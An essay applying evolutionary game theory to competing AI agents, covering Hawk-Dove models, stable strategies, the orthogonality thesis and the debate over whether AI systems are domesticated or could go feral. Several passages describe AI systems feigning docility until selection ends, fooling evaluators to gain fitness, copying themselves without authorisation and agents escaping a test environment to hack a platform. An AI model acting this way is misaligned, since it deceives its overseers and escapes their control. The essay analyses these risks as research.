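# Does selection among competing agents favour negotiation or zero-sum competition?

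## The question, and what it takes for a strategy to survive selection

Evolutionary game theory is the study of populations in which agents of different types interact and the types that do well become more common. It began in biology in the 1970s, largely as an attempt to explain why animals of the same species seldom fight to the death. Social scientists and philosophers later used it to study how beliefs and norms spread. Selection in this sense can happen without genes, as long as agents differ, the differences affect how well they do, and success leads to more copies.

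Two agents that want the same resource can look for a division that suits both, or they can fight and let the winner take everything. The question is whether the agents that remain after a long period of selection tend to bargain or to fight.

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a case close to everyday practice. Many AI assistants built on large language models (LLMs), each working for a different user, share an online service with limited capacity. An assistant can take as much as possible for its user, or hold back so that the service stays fast for everyone. If too many take as much as they can, everyone has to wait. The assistants are anonymous and have no channel for agreeing on a norm. In the simulations, each user then compares results with a random peer, and the more the peer earned, the more likely the user is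 to copy the peer's model and general instructions. In larger groups, this copying produced populations made up mostly of selfish assistants, with low total welfare. Similar pressures act outside simulations, because developers, consumers and regulators influence which AI models are used, banned or copied (*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, 2025).

### Fitness and utility

An agent's fitness is different from its utility function. Fitness is the payoff that determines how fast a type of agent multiplies, while a utility function is a numerical description of what an agent wants, which guides its choices. In the study by Willis and colleagues, half of the assistants had instructions to put the group's welfare first, but users copied assistants based on the payoff each one earned individually. The gap is wider in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), where the agents do not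 know the rules of the market they compete in and so cannot aim at success in it.

According to Alger (2022), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, biologists assumed that individuals inherit strategies and play them automatically, while economists assumed that individuals choose according to their preferences, and took those preferences as given. Later work combines the two approaches. Individuals inherit preferences, the preferences lead to choices, and the choices determine who multiplies. Whether selection on AI systems acts on their final goals in this way is disputed, partly because of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

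The simplest models have no utility functions. Each agent has a fixed strategy, and the only question is which strategies spread. Maynard Smith (1989) writes in *Do Animals Respect Ownership?* that "natural selection replaces reason".

### A contest over shares

The standard description of such a process is the replicator equation, which Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, survey in detail. Let xᵢ be the share of the population that belongs to type i, let fᵢ be the average payoff of that type against the population as it currently stands, and let f̄ be the average payoff of everyone. Then

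dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄).

A type's share of the population grows when it earns more than the average and shrinks when it earns less. Payoffs depend on who else is present, so a type that lives off easy victims can stop growing because it runs short of them. A type with a share of zero stays at zero, so selection can only act on types that mutation or design has already supplied. Imitation leads to the same equation for how shares change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) describes a rule in which each agent compares its payoff with that of a randomly chosen other and, if the other did better, switches to the other's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference.

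Shares always add up to one, so whatever share one type gains, the other types lose. Competition for shares is therefore zero-sum across all types taken together, but this does not make the particular games that the agents play zero-sum. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss, so no agreement could help both.

Suppose three types, A, B and C, each make up a third of a population and each earn 10. A and B then make a deal that raises both their payoffs to 12. If the next generation's shares are proportional to payoffs, A and B rise to about 35 per cent each, and C, which was not part of the deal, falls to about 29. If A and B were the whole population, the same deal would raise both payoffs but leave each type's share at one half. In a population that small, a type's payoff relative to the other's starts to matter, and a type can increase its share by harming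 the other.

Negotiation means reaching a division that each side prefers to its disagreement point, which is what it would get without an agreement. In winner-take-all competition, one side gets the whole prize. The two can overlap, and winner-take-all competition need not be zero-sum. If two agents fight over a prize and risk injury, the winner takes everything, but both would do better by splitting the prize, so the fight is not zero-sum. Both would also do better by agreeing to toss a coin for the prize, even though the toss gives everything to one side.

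### What counts as stable

To find out which strategies last, theorists usually imagine a population in which nearly everyone uses the same strategy, the resident, and ask whether a rare newcomer, the mutant, can spread. An older concept, the Nash equilibrium, is a set of choices in which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone, but a mutant can sometimes spread even from there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a game in which two agents get 2 each if they both choose the first option and 1 each otherwise. If everyone chooses the second option, nobody gains by switching alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But a mutant that chooses the first option loses nothing, and when two such mutants meet they earn 2 each, so they begin to spread.

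We can read the game as a very simple model of deal-making. Agents willing to make a deal invade a population that makes none, because an unanswered offer doesn't lower their payoff. If it lowered their payoff even slightly, say from 1 to 0.9, a single deal-maker would do worse than everyone around it and selection would remove it. A population of deal-makers and a population with none would then both be stable, and which one emerged would depend on history.

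Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, introduced the concept that captures this, the evolutionarily stable strategy or ESS. In the form that later became standard, write π(a, b) for the fitness of an agent that uses strategy a against an agent that uses b. A strategy σ is an ESS if, for every other strategy μ, one of two conditions holds:

- π(σ, σ) > π(μ, σ), or
- π(σ, σ) = π(μ, σ) and π(σ, μ) > π(μ, μ).

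The two conditions come in this order because mutants are rare. Almost every meeting is with a resident, so payoffs against residents determine which strategy does better, and payoffs against mutants matter only if there is a tie. Every ESS is a Nash equilibrium, but some Nash equilibria fail the second condition.

A neutrally stable strategy meets a weaker test, in which the last inequality may be an equality. No mutant can beat it, but some may do just as well and spread by chance. Bomze and Weibull (1995), in *Does Neutral Stability Imply Lyapunov Stability?*, note that many games of interest to economists have neutrally stable strategies but none that pass the stricter test.

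Some games have no ESS. In rock-scissors-paper, each type loses to another, and their shares of the population can cycle forever. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) also stress in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* that a strategy is an ESS only relative to a stated list of alternatives. A proof that fighters resist invasion by pacifists therefore doesn't show whether they would resist negotiators.

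### Hawks and doves

Maynard Smith and Price set out to explain why animals show restraint when they fight each other. Male snakes of many species wrestle without using their fangs, and mule deer bucks do not attack an opponent that has turned its flank to them. The accepted explanation was that all-out fighting would endanger the species. They doubted that selection between groups was strong enough to produce this restraint, and looked for an advantage to the individual.

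The textbook version of their argument, the Hawk-Dove game, has two strategies. Two agents meet over a prize. A hawk fights until it wins or is hurt. A dove displays, but retreats if the other attacks, and two doves share the prize. Let the prize be worth 4 and an injury cost 10, and let each of two fighting hawks have an even chance of winning. The fitness payoffs to the agent on the left are then:

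| | against a hawk | against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −3 | 4 |
| Dove | 0 | 2 |

Neither an all-dove nor an all-hawk population lasts, because a single hawk among doves earns 4 while the doves earn 2, and a single dove among hawks earns 0 while the hawks earn −3. If p is the share of hawks, a hawk earns 4 − 7p on average and a dove earns 2 − 2p, and the two are equal at p = 0.4. Hawks do better and multiply when their share is below 0.4, and doves do when it is above. The population can stay at this share with 40 per cent of the agents always playing hawk, or with every agent playing hawk 40 per cent of the time. In general, the stable share of hawks is the value of the prize divided by the loss from injury.

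The mixed strategy also passes the two-part test. Every strategy earns the same against a population that fights 40 per cent of the time, so the first condition gives a tie. The second condition holds because, against a mutant that fights with any other probability q, the resident earns more than another mutant would, by 5(0.4 − q)², which is always positive.

At this stable point everyone earns 1.2 on average, whereas everyone would earn 2 if all were doves. If p is the share of hawks, the average payoff is 2 − 5p², because somebody always gets the prize and the only loss is from injury when two hawks meet. Every added hawk therefore lowers the average, yet selection still holds hawks at 40 per cent of the population. The simplest games of this kind predict some restraint, but Grafen (1987) observes in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests* that they also predict far more fighting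 than would be good for the population.

Restraint disappears once the prize is worth at least as much as the injury costs, because all-hawk is then an ESS. If the prize rises from 4 to 12, two hawks earn 1 each on average, while a dove among them still earns 0. All-dove would give everyone 6, but doves cannot spread in a population of hawks. When prize and cost are equal, doves and hawks do equally well against hawks, but all-hawk still meets the second condition because a hawk takes the whole prize from a dove, while two doves share it.

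A benefit that all types receive equally doesn't change which types survive either. Hofbauer and Sigmund show that the replicator equation stays the same if one adds a constant to what every type earns against a given opponent. Suppose each dove gives 3 to whomever it meets, without losing anything itself. In a population of only doves, each would now earn 5 instead of 2. But hawks receive the gift too, so the difference between what hawks and doves earn doesn't change, and the stable share of hawks is still 0.4. Generosity helps the generous type only if that type receives more of it than the others do.

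### Retaliation and convention

Hawk and dove are only two strategies. The original computer model of Maynard Smith and Price had five, and agents could respond to what the opponent did during the contest. Winning added 60 to an agent's payoff and serious injury subtracted 100. In a population of hawks, a hawk averaged −19.5 and a "Mouse", which fled from any dangerous attack, averaged 19.5, so a population of hawks was not stable. "Retaliator", which fought by harmless conventional means and escalated only when the opponent did, was stable. Retaliators averaged 29.0 among themselves, and a hawk among them averaged −18.1.

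Maynard Smith and Price called Retaliator an ESS while noting that Mouse did equally well against it. By the two-part definition, Retaliator is only neutrally stable. In a population where nobody attacks, agents that would hit back behave the same as agents that would not, so mice can spread by random drift. With the model's numbers, once mice exceed about 7 per cent of the population, retaliators start to lose out to a type that occasionally attacks to test its opponent and keeps attacking if it meets no resistance.

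Hawk also became stable if a single dangerous blow caused serious injury with a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.1, because the animal that struck first then usually won before its opponent could strike back. Hawk was also the best strategy if retreating unhurt was as bad as being injured, as it would be for an animal that fights once in its life and breeds only if it wins.

Two sides can also avoid fighting by using a difference between their positions, which are rarely identical. *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities* describes two Nash equilibria of Hawk-Dove besides the mixed one, in which one side plays hawk and the other plays dove. Neither equilibrium causes injury. Two indistinguishable strangers cannot use them, because nothing determines which of the two plays hawk. Any difference that both can see is enough to settle this, and Maynard Smith and Parker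 considered ownership. The strategy later called Bourgeois is to play hawk if you hold the resource and dove if you do not.

With the prize at 4 and injury at 10, and each agent the owner half of the time, two Bourgeois agents never fight and average 2 each. Against Bourgeois agents, a hawk wins 4 when it owns and averages −3 when it intrudes, for an overall average of 0.5, and a dove averages 1. So Bourgeois is an ESS. It also displaces the mixture of hawks and doves. The first Bourgeois agent in that mixture earns 1.2, the same as everyone else, but two Bourgeois agents that meet average 2 each, while the hawks and doves average only 0.8 against a Bourgeois agent. Selection among self-interested individuals therefore leads to a Bourgeois population with the same average payoff as a population of doves. This is not negotiation in the full sense, because no one has made an offer, but both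 sides prefer the outcome to a fight.

The convention is arbitrary in the basic game, because the opposite rule, under which owners hand over whatever they hold to the first intruder, is stable under exactly the same conditions (Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell 2006, *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior*). Observers hardly ever report this opposite rule in nature. Critics of the theory have taken this as a sign that owners win because they are stronger or value the territory more, but the experiments that Kokko and colleagues reviewed did not settle the point. In their model, which follows individuals through a lifetime of holding territory or looking for one, respect for owners can evolve in a population that starts with none, though it is often partial. Sharing without any aggression is never stable in this model.

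Grafen raises a more serious objection. Bourgeois is stable only if the prize is worth less than the harm from losing a fight, and a convention can change both values. Where territories last for a long time, breeding requires one and vacancies are rare, an agent without a territory that respects ownership will probably never reproduce. It therefore loses almost nothing by fighting and dying. Such "desperados" challenge the owners, and the convention collapses. Age works better than size as a cue, because the young who give way to the old will one day be old themselves. The same reasoning should apply to bargains generally, because a side left with nothing to lose under an agreement has no reason to keep it.

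### What the answer depends on

Small changes in the set-up have shifted the result from constant fighting to no fighting, and most of those changes were to a few features of the environment.

Which strategies survive depends partly on what agents can observe. The ownership rule needs a cue that both sides can see, and Alger reports that information about the other side's preferences plays a key part in which preferences survive. Maynard Smith and Price suggested that an animal could benefit from being visibly and unmistakably mad, as a bull elephant is during musth, because others then keep out of its way. Musth is a period of heightened aggression marked by a dark secretion that cannot be faked. AI systems might be able to show much more of themselves, since another system could in principle read their code.

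The number of competitors matters because it determines whether an agent gains when a rival loses. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), language models play a game about contributing to a shared target. Selection within a single group favoured the model that contributed least, but from seven or eight agents upwards a different model won, at least when the risk from missing the target was moderate or high. Who gets compared with whom has a similar effect. According to *Pairwise interact-and-imitate dynamics*, all-hawk is the only stable state of Hawk-Dove if agents copy the partner they have just played whenever that partner did better.

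It also matters whether agents meet again. The animals in the 1973 model had no memory of earlier contests, so they could retaliate only within a single fight. Agents that remember their opponents can also retaliate for what an opponent did in an earlier contest.

Whether a strategy survives also depends on which commitments agents can make. A retaliator deters attack only if it will hit back even when doing so harms it too, and an agreed division settles little if either side can reopen it the next day. Animals can make only the commitments their nature gives them. Agents that can sign enforceable contracts, publish their own code or rewrite their own goals can make others, including a commitment to refuse every division except the one that suits them.

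## Whether selection acts on an agent's final goals

In the simplest models, a hawk fights because that is its type, whereas an agent with a utility function fights or bargains because of its goals. Selection can therefore change those goals only if they affect how fast such agents multiply.

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means. The philosopher Nick Bostrom formulated the orthogonality thesis, the claim that intelligence sets almost no limit on an agent's final goals. The reasoning, which Berglas summarises and then rejects in *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, is that intelligence is largely the ability to achieve goals, and that this ability does not determine which goals an agent has. One AI system might aim to help humanity and another to make as many paperclips as possible, and neither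 would be reasoning badly.

The thesis is about which minds could exist. It makes no prediction about which minds will be common after a long period of competition. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a post from April 2026, calls the claim about possible minds "logical orthogonality" and accepts it. It rejects "empirical orthogonality", the claim that arbitrary goals such as making paperclips would still be a likely outcome after realistic training, self-modification and competition. (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström draw a line of their own between strong and weak orthogonality, with agents that rewrite their goals in mind.)

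Most of the dispute is about whether agents with different final goals grow at different rates. If two goals lead to the same behaviour, agents with either goal have the same fitness, and the ratio between their shares stays constant under the replicator equation.

### Arguments that selection favours some goals

Berglas argues that existence is the only final goal that lasts. While people control an AI system, making paperclips helps it to exist, because its owners would switch it off if it stopped. Apple trees benefit from their apples in the same way, since people look after trees that bear fruit. Once people lose control, the argument runs as follows:

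- Making paperclips uses resources that could otherwise go into surviving and growing.
- Now and then, an error produces a system that has lost the paperclip goal and is left with only the drive to exist.
- That system grows faster than the others because it no longer pays for paperclips.
- Over time it displaces them, and a pointless goal that reappears by chance disappears again for the same reason.

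Berglas compares an initial goal to a pencil balanced on its point. It may stay up for a long time, but once it falls it doesn't stand up again by itself.

The argument depends on its first premise, which holds only if the system makes paperclips while it is still competing. Being good at existing also doesn't require wanting to exist. An apple tree is good at existing without wanting anything, and an AI system could be just as good at it because it wants paperclips and understands that it has to survive to make them. Berglas denies that existence is a subgoal of other goals in this way, but selection would keep both this kind of system and the kind whose final goal is to exist.

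The April 2026 post draws on the writings of the philosopher Nick Land. As the post presents his view, selection turns self-preservation, acquiring resources and improving one's own abilities from tools into things that agents want for their own sake. This process leads to intelligence, because intelligence improves all the other means. Human appetites developed in a similar way. Selection favoured wanting food and status because they help people reproduce, but people want them whether or not they want children.

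The post also argues that a goal like making paperclips puts an AI system at a competitive disadvantage. As the system improves its understanding of the world, it has to translate the concept of a paperclip, which comes from everyday human life, into each new and deeper description of reality. It also has to keep treating the goal as final after learning that the goal was an accident of training, and to turn down changes to its motives that would make it more competitive. A rival that simply wants greater capability has none of these disadvantages, and even a small advantage could decide a close race. The post predicts only that the winner will care about something other than paperclips, not that it will be kind to humans.

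The size of this burden is unknown, and the rival may bear it too. "More intelligence" also needs a definition that still applies when the system's understanding of the world changes, and so does "more copies of me" once the copies differ from the original. The post's claim that intelligence beats narrower adaptation is also open to doubt. A commenter points out that ants are very successful without being clever, and that easy copying might favour huge numbers of simple, fast-changing agents over a few very intelligent ones.

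It would count against the post's argument if increasingly capable models kept their literal training targets through major changes in how they understand the world, if self-modifying systems protected their inherited goals instead of drifting towards gaining ever more options, or if agents that optimise for intelligence routinely lost to agents with narrow targets in complex environments. The post also concedes that its argument would offer little comfort if one system with a narrow goal won so early that it could prevent all further competition. It argues that even such a system would have to repair itself, police its own descendants and watch for new threats. Those needs would give the system a reason to stay intelligent, but not to change its final goals.

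### Why selection may be unable to tell goals apart

An agent with almost any long-run goal can begin by acting as if it only wanted to survive. It can gather resources, defend itself and improve its abilities, then pursue its real goal later. If every agent does this, they all behave the same way during the competition, so selection cannot favour some final goals over others.

Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, applies a version of this idea to humans and AI. Suppose AI systems with goals that humans do not share control 1 per cent of the world's resources, and humans control the rest. One might hope that, in expectation, at least 99 per cent of the universe's resources will end up serving human purposes. Christiano takes the argument for this from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. If the humans are divided into 99 groups, each as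 effective at gaining influence as the AI is, then all 100 parties are in the same position, whatever their goals, and each should expect an equal share of the final influence.

The term "strategy stealing" comes from a proof about certain board games in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy, and both would win, which is impossible. In the competition for influence, the "stolen" strategy is whatever works best for gaining flexible resources. An agent can copy that strategy only if it can carry it out. A human group may not understand a superhuman plan, and an AI system that has to go along with its user's mistakes may have to pass up moves that an unconstrained rival would make.

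Selection can act against a final goal when an agent spends resources on it now rather than later, which is how Berglas's paperclip makers lose. If two lineages start at the same size and grow at the same rate, except that one spends 1 per cent of its stock on its final goal in each period, its size relative to the other after t periods is 0.99ᵗ. This is about 37 per cent after 100 periods and 0.7 per cent after 500.

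A lineage that wants paperclips just as much but postpones making them loses nothing. Suppose stock grows by 5 per cent a period, and both lineages start with a stock of 1. After 100 periods, the lineage that spends as it goes has put about 12 units into paperclips and has about 48 left. The lineage that waited has more than 131, all of which it can turn into paperclips, so waiting also served its own goal better.

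This makes two of the post's tests hard to apply. A system that postpones its goal and one that has lost it would both spend their time acquiring resources and options, so an observer who sees only behaviour could mistake a patient paperclip maximiser for evidence of Land's view.

### When goals make a difference to growth

An agent will wait to spend its resources only if it is patient enough. If resources grow by 5 per cent a period, an agent that values a paperclip in the next period at less than about 95 per cent of a paperclip today would rather spend everything immediately. Selection removes such agents whether they want paperclips or gardens. It acts on how agents weigh the present against the future, which is part of their utility function, but not on what they want.

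Some agents have goals they cannot postpone. An agent that wants to keep a particular forest alive has to spend resources on protecting it in every period, because it cannot bring the same trees back later. An agent that wants to relieve suffering as it occurs, or that refuses to use certain methods, also cannot put off acting on its goal. For these agents, the content of the goal does affect growth. Selection favours agents whose goals can be served with general resources at any later date.

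If the competition never ends, it is never safe for a lineage to start using resources on its final goals. A lineage that begins to make paperclips after a million periods falls behind from then on, just as it would have at the start. If the competition does stop at some point, the survivors pursue whatever they wanted all along. Otherwise, the most successful lineages are those that never pursue their goals. Agents in these lineages might still have final goals, but the goals would have no effect on the world.

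Designing successors creates a more general problem. A program that copies itself unchanged also copies its goal exactly, using almost no resources. But agents may have to redesign themselves to remain competitive, and a trained neural network may have no separate part that holds the goal and could be carried over. An agent that cares about paperclips then has to check that each new design will care about them too. If the checks use 1 per cent of its stock in each generation, the lineage shrinks relative to its rivals exactly as in the earlier example. If it skips the checks and 1 per cent of successors lose the goal in each generation, only about 37 per cent of its descendants still have the goal after 100 generations. An agent that is content with any powerful successor does not need these checks and loses nothing by skipping them.

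This advantage is limited. An agent that is content with any successor may produce successors that are not, and these would bring particular goals back into the population. Some faithfulness in reproduction also helps a type spread, because more of its descendants are then of the same type. Selection therefore probably favours agents that accept some change in their successors, and how much change depends on how fast new designs appear and how hard they are to check.

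In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) studies a process of this kind, in which AI systems design their own descendants and humans decide how much computing power those descendants receive. A system's fitness is the amount of computing power its descendants receive. Long-run success depends on what Harris calls the lineage exponent, the geometric mean over generations of the average fitness of a system's descendants. Suppose one design has a fitness of 3 but all its successors have a fitness of 1, while another has a fitness of 1 but all its successors have a fitness of 2. After ten generations, the first line has grown by a factor of 3 and the second by a factor of 512.

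Selection could therefore act on an agent's final goal through the successors the agent is willing to build, even if the goal has no effect on the agent's own performance. An agent that refuses to build a better successor because it fears the successor might abandon that goal leaves a weaker lineage.

Fitness may not rise in this model, because each system could design a worse one. Harris proves that the population concentrates on the highest fitness it can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every system has at least some minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy, one that goes on producing systems like itself. The systems in the model can't communicate or adapt their designs to what others do, so it can't represent bargaining.

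### Human breeders and blind selection

The competing agents discussed so far have mostly been on their own, but today people decide which AI systems to build, copy and run. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that natural selection can still produce selfish systems under these conditions. Boudry and Friederich set out his case and then criticise it in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025).

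Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: variation, unequal spread and inheritance. He expects companies and governments to adopt the most effective agents to beat their rivals, and to hand over more decisions to them. An agent that must never break the law has fewer options than one that must only avoid getting caught, so competition would favour weak constraints. He calls behaviour "selfish" if it spreads a system at the expense of others, whatever the system intends. In nature, altruism evolves mainly among relatives or between partners who can return a favour, and humans would be neither to AI systems far more capable than they are.

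Hendrycks's argument concerns constraints and behaviour more than final goals. A system whose only final goal is profit for its owner could be highly selfish in his sense. AI systems that were selfish towards humans could also still make deals with one another, since systems of similar ability could return each other's favours.

Boudry and Friederich reply that Lewontin's conditions are too weak to support the conclusion. Breeding dogs by killing or sterilising aggressive puppies meets all three conditions, yet it produces docile dogs. Natural selection tends to produce selfish animals when no one with foresight decides which ones reproduce. AI systems are still domesticated in the sense that humans control their reproduction. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and copying itself with small variations. Domesticated systems can still be dangerous, because an army could breed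 AI systems for killing just as people have bred dogs for fighting.

Boudry and Friederich also argue that market competition does not make selection blind, as long as customers and regulators want safe products. Aviation became safer while airlines competed for passengers, and nuclear power became safer under regulation. They acknowledge that AI has a much wider range of uses than either, and that its developers understand its inner workings less well. They think these differences make AI harder to regulate, but they see no reason why the differences would favour an instinct for dominance. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees, arguing that people select AI systems for usefulness and that this makes the systems submissive, even sycophantic.

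But sycophancy is also a sign that breeders reward systems for pleasing them, which may not serve their interests. Harris considers a case where fitness is the sum of a system's real usefulness and its success at deceiving the humans who evaluate it. A system with 7 points of usefulness and 3 of deception has a fitness of 10, while an honest system with 8 points of usefulness has a fitness of 8. After ten generations, the deceptive line has grown more than nine times as much as the honest one. Because selection here favours deception as well as usefulness, Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tasks instead of human judgement.

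*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models humans who can restore AI systems after failures or give more resources to those whose behaviour they like. In this model, selection can favour a mixture of behaviour that benefits humans and behaviour that serves the AI system itself, because the mixture grows faster in the long run than either alone. If humans aim their support too inaccurately, selection does not favour any behaviour that benefits them.

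An AI system that understands how humans select could also defeat the breeder by acting docile until selection is over. Boudry and Friederich answer that only an already selfish system would want to do this, so the argument assumes its conclusion. This is a fair reply to the claim that selection creates selfishness. But by the reasoning behind strategy-stealing, a system with almost any long-run goal would have reason to act docile, and a breeder who judges by behaviour could not tell the goals apart. Boudry and Friederich explicitly leave aside the argument that self-preservation and power are useful for many different goals.

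They do agree with Hendrycks that selfish and dominant systems would be likely if AI systems went feral, that is, if they reproduced without human supervision and competed for resources over many generations. Even then, very intelligent systems might direct their own evolution with foresight, in which case selection would not be blind.

### The 2026 exchange

Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, criticised the comparison with domestication in *PNAS* in April 2026. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they point out that farmers bred animals for traits that don't help an animal escape, whereas developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which does help with escape. They add that any imperfect control over reproduction selects most strongly for whatever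 evades it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), answers that chess programs have become far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control. This is weak evidence about systems that can write code and use the internet, because a chess program can act only on the board. Müller and colleagues had objected that anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, so no one is in charge of selection. Boudry replies, more persuasively, that thousands of independent breeders produced the different dog breeds, and that having many selectors with different tastes makes it less likely that all AI systems converge on one type. He expects some AI systems to go feral eventually, by accident or through malice, but compares them to computer viruses, which have been in an arms race with antivirus software for decades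 without causing a true catastrophe.

*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, July 2026) argues that humans can judge complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour, which makes rare but catastrophic failures hard to test for. It also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in the host computer. Evolution did not produce these abilities, as the paper acknowledges, but they remove one obstacle to evolution outside human control.

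Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?* (2026), replies that dog breeders also judged only outward traits for thousands of years. But an AI system, unlike a dog, may understand the test. Boudry mainly argues that "goal" means two different things. Evolved animals have lasting drives tied to their own survival, while AI systems have narrow, context-dependent targets and do nothing without a request. Boudry adds, quoting the researcher Eric Drexler, that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on whole systems that struggle to survive. Berglas similarly observes of software parts that if a better theorem prover appears, the old one "dies" while the system that used it carries on. If developers or the systems themselves can swap parts freely, the thing that selection copies may not be the thing that has the final goal.

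Readers of Boudry's essay objected that AI agents now pursue goals over longer periods, and cited an incident in which agents running on OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident counts against the idea that systems without an evolutionary history of competition will stay within their instructions. It does not support Hendrycks's mechanism, because the agents did not become dangerous by competing to leave copies over many generations.

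### Goals alike in form and goals shared in content

If selection does favour one kind of final goal, whether the survivors get along depends on whether that goal refers to the agent that holds it. Two agents that both want "more copies of me" have goals that are alike in form, but "me" refers to a different agent in each case. If there is room for only 100 copies, each copy of one takes the place of a copy of the other, so the agents are rivals. Two agents that both want "more paperclips", no matter who makes them, want the same outcome. They are allies, and the less efficient one has reason to hand its factories to the other.

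Rivals can still have reasons to negotiate. Suppose two agents that want copies of themselves compete for hardware that can run 100 copies, and a fight would destroy a fifth of it. If each has an even chance of winning the remainder, each can expect 40 copies from fighting and would get 50 from an equal split. Berglas doubts that AI systems would have much need to cooperate, because a system could run its own mind on a rival's hardware. But it would first have to take the hardware, and if the rival could defend it, trying to take it could leave the system worse off than a deal would.

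Different goals can make agreement easier. If one agent mainly wants metal and another mainly wants energy, each can give up what it values less. If selection made both want all resources equally, it would remove this opportunity for trade, although both would still gain from avoiding a fight.

Land's "more intelligence" can mean more for the agent itself or more in total. Agents that each want to become more intelligent compete for the same chips. Agents that want to maximize total intelligence should give their chips to whichever of them can best use the chips. Selection affects the two goals differently, because giving away chips helps an agent's goal spread only if the recipient shares that goal.

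## Whether selection favours spite, selfishness or altruism

An agent with altruistic preferences gives up some of its own fitness to raise another agent's, and an agent with spiteful preferences gives up some to lower another's. Selection leaves only selfish agents, which care only about their own fitness, mainly when agents cannot see what their opponents want. In that case, altruism and spite use up resources without helping the agent multiply. When agents can see what their opponents want, an agent's preferences also change how its opponents behave, and this can raise its fitness by more than acting on those preferences lowers it.

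### The indirect evolutionary approach

The economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced the standard method for studying this in 1992. It later became known as the indirect evolutionary approach, because selection acts on behaviour only by way of the preferences behind it. A model of this kind has five steps:

- Each agent inherits a utility function.
- Agents meet in random pairs and play a game.
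- Each agent makes the choice that its own utility function ranks highest, given what the other does, so the two choices form a Nash equilibrium in terms of utility.
- The choices determine each agent's fitness.
- Types with higher average fitness become more common, and the cycle repeats.

In these models, behaviour adjusts quickly and preferences change slowly, so every pair reaches its equilibrium before the mix of types changes much. The stability test is the same as for strategies, except that mutants differ from residents in their utility function.

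Hawks and doves do the same thing whoever they meet, but an agent with a utility function may respond differently to different opponents, so a mutant can also gain by changing what the residents do. Alger and Weibull (2018), in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, trace this idea to the economist Thomas Schelling, who pointed out in 1960 that a commitment can be an advantage if others know about it. In Güth and Yaari's example, a simple game between two players who knew each other's preferences, a taste for reciprocating was evolutionarily stable.

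### Spite in a shared fishery

Alger illustrates the method with two people who fish in the same lake. If one of them puts in effort x and the other puts in effort y, the fitness of the first is

w(x, y) = (m + ky)x − x².

Here m is the return on each unit of effort when the other person stays at home, x² is the cost of the effort, and k is the change in that return per unit of the other person's effort. Let m be 10 and k be −1/2, so each unit of the other person's effort lowers that return by half a unit because it leaves fewer fish.

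Each agent's utility is its own fitness plus α times the fitness of the other:

u(x, y) = w(x, y) + α·w(y, x).

The weight α is zero for a selfish agent, positive for an altruist and negative for a spiteful agent. Setting the derivative of u with respect to x to zero gives the agent's best effort, x = (m + k(1 + α)y)/2. A selfish agent's best effort in this lake is 5 − y/4, so two selfish agents each choose an effort of 4 and have a fitness of 16.

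Suppose a mutant with α = −1/2 appears, and everyone can see its utility function. When it meets a selfish resident, it chooses about 4.52 and the resident chooses about 3.87. The mutant earns 16.02 and the resident 14.98. Residents almost always meet other residents and earn 16, so the mutant does slightly better and spite spreads.

The mutant gains only because the resident backs off. If the resident had kept its effort at 4, the mutant would have chosen 4.5 and earned 15.75, less than a selfish agent would. The resident does not back off out of fear or generosity. A lake with more competition gives a lower return on effort, so a selfish agent fishes less. The resident's loss contributes almost nothing to the mutant's success, because in a large population very few residents ever meet a mutant. (In a small population, harming a rival can be an advantage in itself.)

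Selection does not favour strong spite. A mutant with a weight of −1 would choose an effort of 5 and earn 15.6 against a selfish resident, so it could not invade. A mutant with a weight of −1/2 can invade but cannot last as the resident type, because two agents with this weight earn 14.8 each, while a selfish agent that meets one of them earns 14.98. The stable weight must lie between −1/2 and zero.

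### How to find the stable weight

Suppose everyone has the same weight α except a mutant, whose slightly different weight leads it to fish a little more than the others. The extra fishing affects the mutant's fitness in two ways.

The first is the direct effect of its own extra effort. Residents have already chosen the effort that maximises their utility, which is their own fitness plus α times the other's, so a little more effort leaves that sum unchanged. If the extra effort changes the other's fitness by D, it must therefore change the agent's own fitness by −αD.

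The second effect comes from the opponent's response. For each extra unit of effort by the mutant, the opponent changes its own effort by k(1 + α)/2 units, as the formula for the best effort shows. The situation is symmetric, so each unit of that change affects the mutant's fitness by D. The two effects balance when

α = k(1 + α)/2, which gives α* = k/(2 − k).

The stable weight therefore equals the change in the opponent's effort in response to one more unit of effort. It is negative if opponents back off and positive if they put in more effort too.

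In the fishery, α* is −0.2, so everyone chooses an effort of about 4.17 and earns 15.6. A selfish mutant would earn a little less, and so would a mutant with a weight of −1/2. Selection has made everyone worse off than in the selfish population, where each earned 16. If they had all cooperated fully, each would have chosen an effort of 3.33 and earned 16.7.

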